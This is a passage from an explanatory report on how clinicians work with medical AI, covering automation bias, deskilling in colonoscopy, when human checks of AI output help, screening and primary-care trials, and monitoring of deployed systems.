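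The AI reduced the average error in experts' estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. But of the 67 times that experts switched to the AI's side of the line, 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 29 did the opposite. The 38 harmful switches were about 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier studies of other specialties.

Anchoring helps to explain these switches. On average, experts' final estimates were weighted about 0.55 towards their own first estimate and 0.44 towards the AI's. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. She has moved less than halfway, which is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as she is, but she has crossed the 25% threshold. If the true figure is 20%, the laboratory may run the test on too few tumour cells and miss a mutation that should guide treatment.

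For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. The time limit didn't increase the number of harmful switches, which was 19 with and without it. But the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points, and the experts gave the AI's figure more weight across all the timed images. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The experts also tended to resist advice that contradicted their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong.

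The 7% is a rough figure. It understates the risk from a wrong suggestion because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. But experts often give a different estimate when they see the same image again, and the researchers didn't have them repeat the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches might have happened anyway.

### From experiments to wards

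Vignette studies and experiments with stored images have a great advantage over observations on a ward. Researchers know the right answer and control what the software shows, so they can establish that wrong output causes mistakes. These studies can't establish how often this happens to patients, partly because they contain far more errors than most software in use should make. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases, and the AI was wrong on 28 of Taib and colleagues' 60 mammograms.

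The number of right answers physicians lose by deferring to a tool depends on how often the tool is wrong. For every 1,000 decisions, CORA was wrong in 125. Physicians had been right at first in about 65 of these and gave up their answer in 23. If CORA had been wrong in only 20 of 1,000 and physicians had behaved the same way, they would have lost about 4 right answers. But doctors who rarely see an error may become less watchful, and if they were twice as likely to give up a right answer, they would lose about 7. A session of about an hour can't reproduce the trust that builds up over months of correct output, or any loss of the doctor's own skill over that time.

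Other differences could make the effect on wards smaller or larger. A ward doctor can examine the patient, order another test or see that a treatment isn't working, so she has more chances to catch an error than someone reading a written case. She also knows that a mistake could hurt somebody. But she may be tired and interrupted, and a long list of patients creates a different kind of pressure from a ten-second countdown.

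Hospitals could look for automation bias in their records by counting how often doctors override the software, but Sánchez warns that this rate is hard to interpret. A very low rate may mean that doctors accept everything or that the software is very accurate, while a high rate may mean that they are alert to its errors or tired of its alarms. To calculate the two reliance measures from the CORA study, a hospital would have to record each doctor's answer before showing them the software's, and later find out which was right. Breast screening is a good place to try this because biopsies and later scans eventually reveal most of the cancers that were present.

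## Do clinicians lose skills by working with AI?

A doctor can catch the software's mistakes only if she can do the task reasonably well herself. In the CORA study, physicians could stick with a correct answer when given wrong advice only because they had first reached that answer alone. Suppose software marks 80 of every 100 growths in the bowel, and the doctor finds 70% of the 20 it misses. Together they miss 6. If her rate falls to 50%, they miss 10 with the same software.

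### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning it faster

Deskilling is the loss of ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with AI. In never-skilling, a trainee who has always worked with AI doesn't develop the ability at all, because the software does the work she would have learned from. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces both terms to Berzin and Topol, who also describe mis-skilling, in which a clinician learns the software's errors as if they were correct. But AI could also help trainees learn. A trainee who sees the software point out hundreds of flat, pale growths may learn to spot them without it.

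Researchers have to test people with the AI switched off to find out which of these is happening, because better results with the AI on show only that the software helps.

According to Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, researchers usually attribute deskilling to lack of practice, because clinicians now mostly supervise tasks they used to do. A doctor who expects an alert may also get into the habit of searching less carefully. A habit can form within weeks and may disappear as quickly, whereas a lost skill has to be relearned.

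### How software finds polyps

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. She is looking for polyps, especially adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer. The AI software analyses the video as she works and draws a green box around anything suspicious, and she decides whether to remove it.

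The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas.

The first randomised trials found large gains in adenoma detection. Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues, in *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial*, assigned 685 patients at three Italian centres to colonoscopy with or without detection software. The adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it. The software mainly helped endoscopists find adenomas smaller than 10 mm. In another early trial, cited by Sánchez, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

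*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) pooled 44 trials and found a smaller gain, from 36.7% to 44.7%. The American Gastroenterological Association nevertheless made no recommendation on the software in 2025, because the evidence that it prevents cancers or deaths was too weak.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well endoscopists performed without AI once they were used to working with it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021 for a larger trial, which used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

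The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Their detection rate in unassisted procedures fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not change.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the rate to fall, because other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that busier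 or more tired doctors may have found less. Busy doctors might also withdraw the camera faster, but the study had no data on withdrawal times.

The patients may have changed too. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy, and people on a waiting list may be less likely to have adenomas. On days with AI in the second period, the rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved earlier without AI. A change in the patients would lower both later rates, but deskilling could too, if the software made up for only part of the lost skill.

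Rates fell the most at the two centres where they had started highest, at one of them by 12.1 points from 39.7%. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three. Regression to the mean doesn't easily explain the fall in the average across all four centres, since they were in the study because of the larger trial and not because their rates were high. The best check would have been to compare them with similar centres that didn't use AI over the same months. If rates had fallen there too, the software would not be the cause.

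Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a hospital could probably correct a habit more easily than a lost skill.

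### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. Yuichi Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

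| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Unassisted colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 | 678 and 476 |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Time of the second test | AI-free days, with AI still in use on others | After AI was removed | After AI was removed |
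| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Rate with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Unassisted rate afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Change in the odds of detection, unassisted (plausible range) | −31% (−47% to −11%) | −7% (−24% to +12%) | +3% (−21% to +34%) |

The inexperienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappears after adjusting for who did each procedure. Three of the group's seven members did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so most of the results in that phase came from colleagues who already had high rates.

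The Norwegian registry counts polyps of at least 5 mm, which the endoscopist measures by eye against an instrument, while the Polish rate includes the smallest adenomas. Both results could be right if doctors who are used to AI miss more tiny adenomas but still find the larger ones. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation, which would make the decline in the Polish rate less dangerous than it appears.

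Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any habit of waiting for the green box was fresh, while any such habit among the Norwegians may have faded by the time they were retested. The amount of exposure is a less likely explanation. The experienced Norwegians did an average of 181 colonoscopies with AI, while the Polish data contain about 39 for each endoscopist, although that figure leaves out screening examinations and the first 100 procedures at each centre. But the software didn't raise the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to rely on it much.

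The researchers planned the trial to detect a five-point rise while AI was on, and it had limited power to detect a small lasting loss. The experienced group's unassisted rate afterwards could plausibly have been anywhere from roughly 23% to 31%. That range just excludes a six-point fall like the one in Poland, but not a fall of four or five points. The trial also had no group that never used AI. The inexperienced endoscopists gained about 17 months' experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling.

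### Longer and larger studies

A Japanese hospital installed AI software for detecting adenomas in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed results for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. The detection rate without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with a rate of at least 25% improved even in unassisted procedures, while those who started lower stayed about the same.

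This result is reassuring because three years is long enough for a slow loss of skill to show. But doctors can also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study left out beginners. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the team included developers of the software.

The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. It compared 42 randomly chosen facilities that received computer-aided detection software with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities that received the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

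In the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues suspected that AI had looked good in earlier trials partly because doctors in the comparison groups used it at other times and had become worse without it. The veterans' study helps to settle this question because its comparison facilities had not received the software, so deskilling there can't explain the gain of about five points. That gain is smaller than in the early trials, though.

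The study can't show whether doctors at the AI facilities got worse at working without the software, because nobody recorded which procedures used it. If their unaided skills did decline, the software's help more than made up for it. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. This should help patients now, but it will leave researchers without a comparison group.

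### Trainees

Never-skilling is harder to study than deskilling because a trainee has no earlier level of skill to compare with. Researchers have to train one group with AI and another without it, then test both unaided. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, found that none of the trials had done this, and that all measured detection while the software was on. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports that an editorial on the veterans study warns that trainees could come to rely on AI, which would hide their weaknesses until they had to work without it.

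One study that tested trainees unaided found the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six endoscopists in Kraków, three of whom had trained with AI. In their first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies after training, those three had a detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seemed to spend about a minute longer withdrawing the camera, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look carefully.

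This result is less firm than it looks because the study, despite including 6,000 patients, compared only three people with three others and did not assign them at random. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the gap.

Other specialties have tested AI as a teaching aid. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those taught with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *AI-driven intelligent training enhances clinical competence in oncology residency*, a randomised trial, trainees who had used an AI teaching system still scored higher after three months than those who had not (91.2% against 76.8%). *ChatGPT-4o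 with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* found that a chatbot worked best alongside a human teacher, but the study tested trainees with multiple-choice questions, not with a scanner.

These trials used AI to teach, which is different from having it do the work during an ordinary shift. Some of the literature is also of doubtful quality. *Application of an artificial-intelligence–based transesophageal echocardiography simulation system in residency training*, a published trial, has the note "Replace numbers with your real data before submission" under its results table, so its figures may be placeholders.

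The clearest experiment on learning while AI does the work comes from outside medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The trial covered a single task, so it can't show whether they would have caught up after more practice.

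### Diagnostic reasoning

No study has yet shown whether doctors who ask a language model for possible diagnoses for months become worse at diagnosing without it. Sánchez looked for studies of doctors' unaided performance after using AI, and the only one he relies on is the Polish colonoscopy study. Finding a polyp is a narrow visual task, while a doctor who asks a language model for diagnoses hands over a different kind of work, including deciding what to ask the patient and which findings matter.

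Surveys can't establish whether clinicians lose skills by working with AI. Lenharo reports that 77% of US physicians in one survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* found similar concern among lung specialists in ten countries, most of whom worked where AI was still rare, but notes that it measured opinions, not ability. Lenharo also describes a study of accountants who had used automated software for more than ten years. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, which gives some reason for concern about long exposure.

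### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills can disappear without harming patients. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

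The comparison holds for a skill that doctors need only as a back-up, provided the new technology can also serve as that back-up. It is weaker for a skill that doctors also use to check the technology. A surgeon who operates through a keyhole still sees and judges what she is doing, but an endoscopist who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma cannot tell when the software has missed one. Hospitals that rely on endoscopists to catch what the software misses therefore need to know how well those endoscopists perform without it. They could find out in much the same way as the Polish centres did, by switching the software off on randomly chosen days and tracking each endoscopist's detection rate, though patients seen on those days would lose any benefit the software brings.

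## When does a human check improve the result?

A human check improves the result when the clinician corrects more of the software's errors than she introduces by overruling its correct answers. This gets harder as the software becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors for her to correct and more correct answers she might overrule.

### A simple model of checking

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a clinician checks every answer. She corrects a share *d* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct answers. The errors that remain are those she missed plus those she introduced:

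final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases if she corrects 40% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct answers.

| AI's error rate | AI's errors | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Errors left | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 29 | 41 | 4.1% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 29 | 59 | 5.9% |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | 28 | 70 | 7.0% |
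| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 | 14.4% |

The same clinician, checking equally well, makes the result worse when the system's error rate is 5% and better when it is 20%. At the break-even point she introduces exactly as many errors as she corrects, so ed = (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives:

break-even error rate = f ÷ (d + f)

Here the break-even point is 0.03 ÷ 0.43, or about 7%. It would fall to 3.6% if she caught 80% of the errors instead of 40%, or if she overturned only 1.5% of the correct answers instead of 3%.

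The CORA study, in which physicians answered questions about skin disease, provides the counts needed to estimate both shares. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of these, so d was about 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of them, so f was about 10%. The break-even point was therefore about 24%, roughly twice CORA's error rate of 12.5%. A human check could have improved on CORA alone only if CORA had been wrong much more often or the physicians had judged its answers better.

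In the model, d and f stay the same however accurate the system is. In practice, a clinician who rarely meets an error may look less carefully, so d may be lowest for the most accurate systems. All errors also count as equally harmful in the model. If each error she corrected would have done five times as much harm as each one she introduced, the break-even point would drop from 7% to 1.5%, and checking the system with a 5% error rate would be worthwhile.

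The model also uses software acting alone as the baseline for judging the human check. A hospital that would never allow software to act alone needs to compare clinicians using the software with clinicians working without it, which can give a different answer.

### Clinician, AI and both together

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians mentioned in the first section, made both comparisons. It ran in late 2023, when 14 of the physicians had used a language model at most once. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, with a plausible range from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the plausible range was 2 to 30 points because the result rests on three runs through six cases. The researchers had also refined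 their instructions to the model in advance, while the physicians had to write their own.

In a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (plausible range 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

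Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way for physicians and AI to work together would help with diagnosis. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the physician, then to set out where the two agreed and disagreed and to comment on each diagnosis. The 70 physicians either saw the AI's analysis first or gave their own answers first. The cases and scoring were the same as in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial.

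| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |

Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the new arrangement, because GPT-4 alone did about as well as before. But their physicians were also more used to language models, which could explain part of the gain. The 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who then saw the AI's opinion and had a second chance at each case. No control group reconsidered its answers without AI. The difference between the AI alone and the physicians using it could be due to chance.

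A much stronger model did not remove the problem. The 101 physicians in the NOHARM study wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 but still scored below the leading models working alone. Wu and colleagues report that some physicians assigned to use AI didn't use it. Those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages was not associated with better plans. The gap in scores between physicians who used AI and those who didn't was wider than the gap between the assigned groups, but users and non-users may have differed in other ways, such as skill.

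Plans that combined the physician's and the assistant's recommendations would have scored higher than either alone, so a physician might do better by starting with both lists and removing an item only for a reason. But the scoring counted medical harm and not cost, so it would not fully penalise a plan with many unnecessary tests.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, and called the evidence highly uncertain. Written cases probably favour the AI, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and recorded the important findings. On a ward, a clinician may correct the software after noticing something missing from the record, but the reviewed trials could not measure such corrections.

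### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in routine breast screening among 105,934 women. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists did 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44%. The false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups.

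Finding more cancers helps patients only if some of those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. One sign of this is a drop in interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The result showed that AI screening was not appreciably worse, but chance could easily explain the difference. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

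Those rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference of 11, while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Most of the extra cancers were invasive but small. Many might have turned up at the next screening, in which case earlier treatment could help. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating them would do only harm. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither this kind of overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

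The trial did not test whether radiologists improve on the software's results, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It does show that a screening programme can remove nearly half of its human readings without finding fewer cancers, if it chooses the right ones to remove.

### Primary care in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in 16 clinics with 9,691 patients. The patients saw clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the AI tool built into their record system and the other 51 to use the same system without it.

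The software checked the clinicians' work. It read what the officer had entered, suggested diagnoses and treatments, and showed a green, yellow or red alert. The officer could ignore it.

Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The largest clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so AI may have had a useful benefit or none at all. The researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone.

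Clinicians with AI kept better records. Reviewers rated 2,000 consultations without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Some clinicians may have known something that wasn't in the notes, but much of the good advice probably never affected the patient's care.

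### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Part of the improvement in Kenya may have come from better notes rather than better treatment. The software prompted officers to complete their notes, and the reviewers judged care from those notes. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly differ between the groups.

A real improvement in treatment can be hard to see in the results because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients get the wrong treatment, and AI leads clinicians to correct 30 of these decisions. If one in ten wrongly treated patients gets worse within two weeks, three fewer patients get worse, and the failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group, compared with fewer than 5,000 in the Kenyan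 trial, and it would need more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients.

Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. There were 33 in the whole trial, and the researchers say a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on such events (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. For example, starting treatment for high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later.

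A trial of this size could easily have missed a small benefit to the Kenyan patients, but neither that possibility nor the clinicians' better scores are enough to show that the patients benefited.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the AI's answer first with physicians who committed to their own answer first, a step that might keep the AI's answer from swaying them. The physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher overall, a difference that chance could explain. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference.

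This result doesn't settle which order is safer. GPT-4 was usually right on these cases, so physicians gained by moving towards its answers. The researchers planted no errors, and judging first should help mainly when the AI is wrong. Even then, it doesn't fully protect against the AI's errors. The CORA physicians all answered first, but when CORA wrongly disagreed with their correct answers, they still gave up about a third of them.

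A physician who answers first can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the researchers counted how often the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the AI had already received the physician's answer, even though the researchers had told it to disregard that answer. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it has partly repeated her view.

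Software could avoid both problems by analysing the case before it receives the doctor's answer and showing its analysis only after she has answered. This would also give the hospital a record of what she thought without AI. But answering first takes time, and a doctor in a hurry may type anything to reach the next screen.

### Sending only some cases to a person

A hospital could instead ask clinicians to check only the cases that the software is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the software marks 200 of the 1,000 cases in the model above as uncertain, and these include 35 of the 50 errors. The clinician corrects 14 of the 35 and wrongly overturns about 5 of the 165 correct answers. That leaves 41 errors, compared with 50 if nobody checked and 59 if she checked every case, and she reviews only a fifth of the cases.

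These gains depend on how accurately the software measures its own uncertainty. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which medical text systems became more reliable when they could decline to answer in uncertain cases. But a language model's stated confidence can be a very poor guide, as in the psychiatric test described earlier. The 800 unmarked cases in the example contain 15 errors that no clinician would see. The hospital would have to check a random sample of those cases to estimate how many errors it was missing.

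MASAI sorted mammograms by how suspicious they looked, and the results of such sorting can change with the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would have had one reader instead of two. Only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, scored 10 with either version, so most of them would also have had just one reader.

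### A second reader

Two readers catch more than one reader does if they tend to miss different things. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI was a third reader. If its score exceeded a set level, the mammogram went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading.

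This arrangement prevents the AI from influencing the radiologists' first reading, because they don't see its output. The AI can still influence the discussion, because the participants know why they are discussing the mammogram. The arrangement also adds to the radiologists' work, whereas MASAI's reduces it.

The second reader can also be another AI model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, review by a second model beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average, but some combinations did worse than the best single model. The formula for a human check applies here too, since a weak AI reviewer also introduces errors. A second model costs far less than a second doctor, but it works from the same written information and can't go back to the patient.

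### Warning cues

The trial by Qazi and colleagues showed that physicians trained in AI still followed planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested whether a warning would help. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw two cues. One reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgment of three models from other families.

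Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The cues may have helped physicians see which cases needed a close look, and so catch a larger share of the errors. But the trial can't show which of the two cues raised the scores.

The benefit also depends on whether the other models recognise the error. The researchers had created the errors by altering recommendations, and another model may spot these more easily than a mistaken belief that several models picked up from the same sources. If the models shared the mistake, the light would be green, and the physician might trust the wrong answer more than she would without it. Errors also appeared in half the cases. If they appeared in 1 of 50, most red lights might be false alarms, and doctors could learn to ignore them. The Kenyan clinicians, who saw similar colours all day, often didn't act fully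 on justified red alerts.

### Time and authority

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that having a person in the process is not enough if that person can't reliably detect errors, has too little time to question the output, or receives too many recommendations. It suggests matching the check to the risk. For example, staff could review administrative work afterwards, while software that diagnoses or treats needs a check beforehand.

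Careful checking takes time, so clinics may not be able to reproduce the benefits of a study based on written cases unless they see fewer patients. Everett and colleagues' physicians spent an average of between 10 and 12 minutes on each written case, with no patient to question or examine. In Kenya, a whole consultation took a median of 11 minutes. Even the extra two minutes per case in the GPT-4 management trial would add 40 minutes to a day with 20 patients.

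The person checking also needs the power to act on her doubts. In the earlier example of an autonomous sepsis system, a nurse who saw the pump giving too much fluid to a patient with heart failure would need to be able to stop it immediately, without first finding a doctor or filling in a form. The hospital's rules can also discourage overrides without forbidding them. If a doctor can accept the software's advice with one click but has to explain in writing why she rejected it, she may object only when she is quite sure the advice is wrong.

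### Logging overrides

A hospital can estimate d and f for its own staff, but not from a count of overrides alone. In the earlier example of a system with a 5% error rate, the clinician would override the system in about 49 of 1,000 cases, correcting 20 errors and introducing 29. The logged override rate would be 4.9%, which sounds reasonable even though most of the overrides were mistakes.

To find this out, someone has to establish the right answer for the overridden cases, ideally without knowing which answer came from the software. The hospital also has to review some of the accepted cases, since these contain the errors that the clinician missed. Here she accepted 951 answers, 30 of them wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain about 6 errors on average. The estimate would be imprecise, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, but the hospital would learn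 that errors were getting through.

The log should therefore record the software's output and version, the clinician's final decision and the reason for any override. If the clinician judged the case before seeing the output, the log should record that initial judgment too. Staff could then look for patterns, such as doctors overruling the software mostly for elderly patients. Staff who report a problem should also be able to see what happened afterwards, or they may stop reporting.

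Hospitals should be careful about using override logs to rank individual doctors. A doctor who knows that the hospital counts her overrides may change how often she overrides the AI without checking its output any better.

### Monitoring after launch

Whether a human check corrects more errors than it introduces can change after a hospital installs a system. If the software's error rate rises from 5% to 20%, a check that used to do harm becomes useful. If a new version makes fewer errors, a useful check may start to do harm. Dataset shift can also change the error rate, even if the software stays the same.

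*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals track false alarms, overrides, follow-up tests and patients' outcomes, and compare them across patient groups and types of equipment. It also says that hospitals should require approval for each software update and be able to suspend the system or return to an earlier version. To do this, a hospital needs to give someone the authority to act and decide in advance what would trigger the action. It might, for example, suspend a sepsis model if its sensitivity in a monthly audit fell below a set level. Without such a rule, staff may keep waiting for another month's data while the figures worsen.

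Hospitals get little help from research in choosing these rules. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it had little detail on which measures or statistical methods to use.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians after launch. The article doesn't name the review or its authors, and the review remains untraced, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. Even if the count is right, it doesn't support the article's statement that human oversight "vanishes" when software goes live.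 Researchers may not have described arrangements that existed, and clinicians may have kept checking individual cases even when nobody had a formal duty to monitor the system as a whole.

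## What risks does AI bring to medical research?

Doctors and hospitals rely on published research to choose treatments and software, and researchers now use AI at every stage of producing it. Researchers usually start with data about patients, which they analyse and describe in a paper, and a journal asks other researchers to review it. Later, a systematic review may combine the paper with similar studies, and a committee may base a guideline on that review. An early error can reach the guideline because people at each stage rarely repeat earlier work.

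### Data of unknown origin

A team at Queensland University of Technology examined stroke and diabetes datasets that anyone can download from a machine-learning website. According to QUT (2026), the datasets came with almost no information about where the data came from or whether the patients were real, yet 125 peer-reviewed studies had used them. There is evidence that three prediction models based on the data have been used in clinical practice. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that the journal Scientific Reports has retracted three of the papers that used the datasets.

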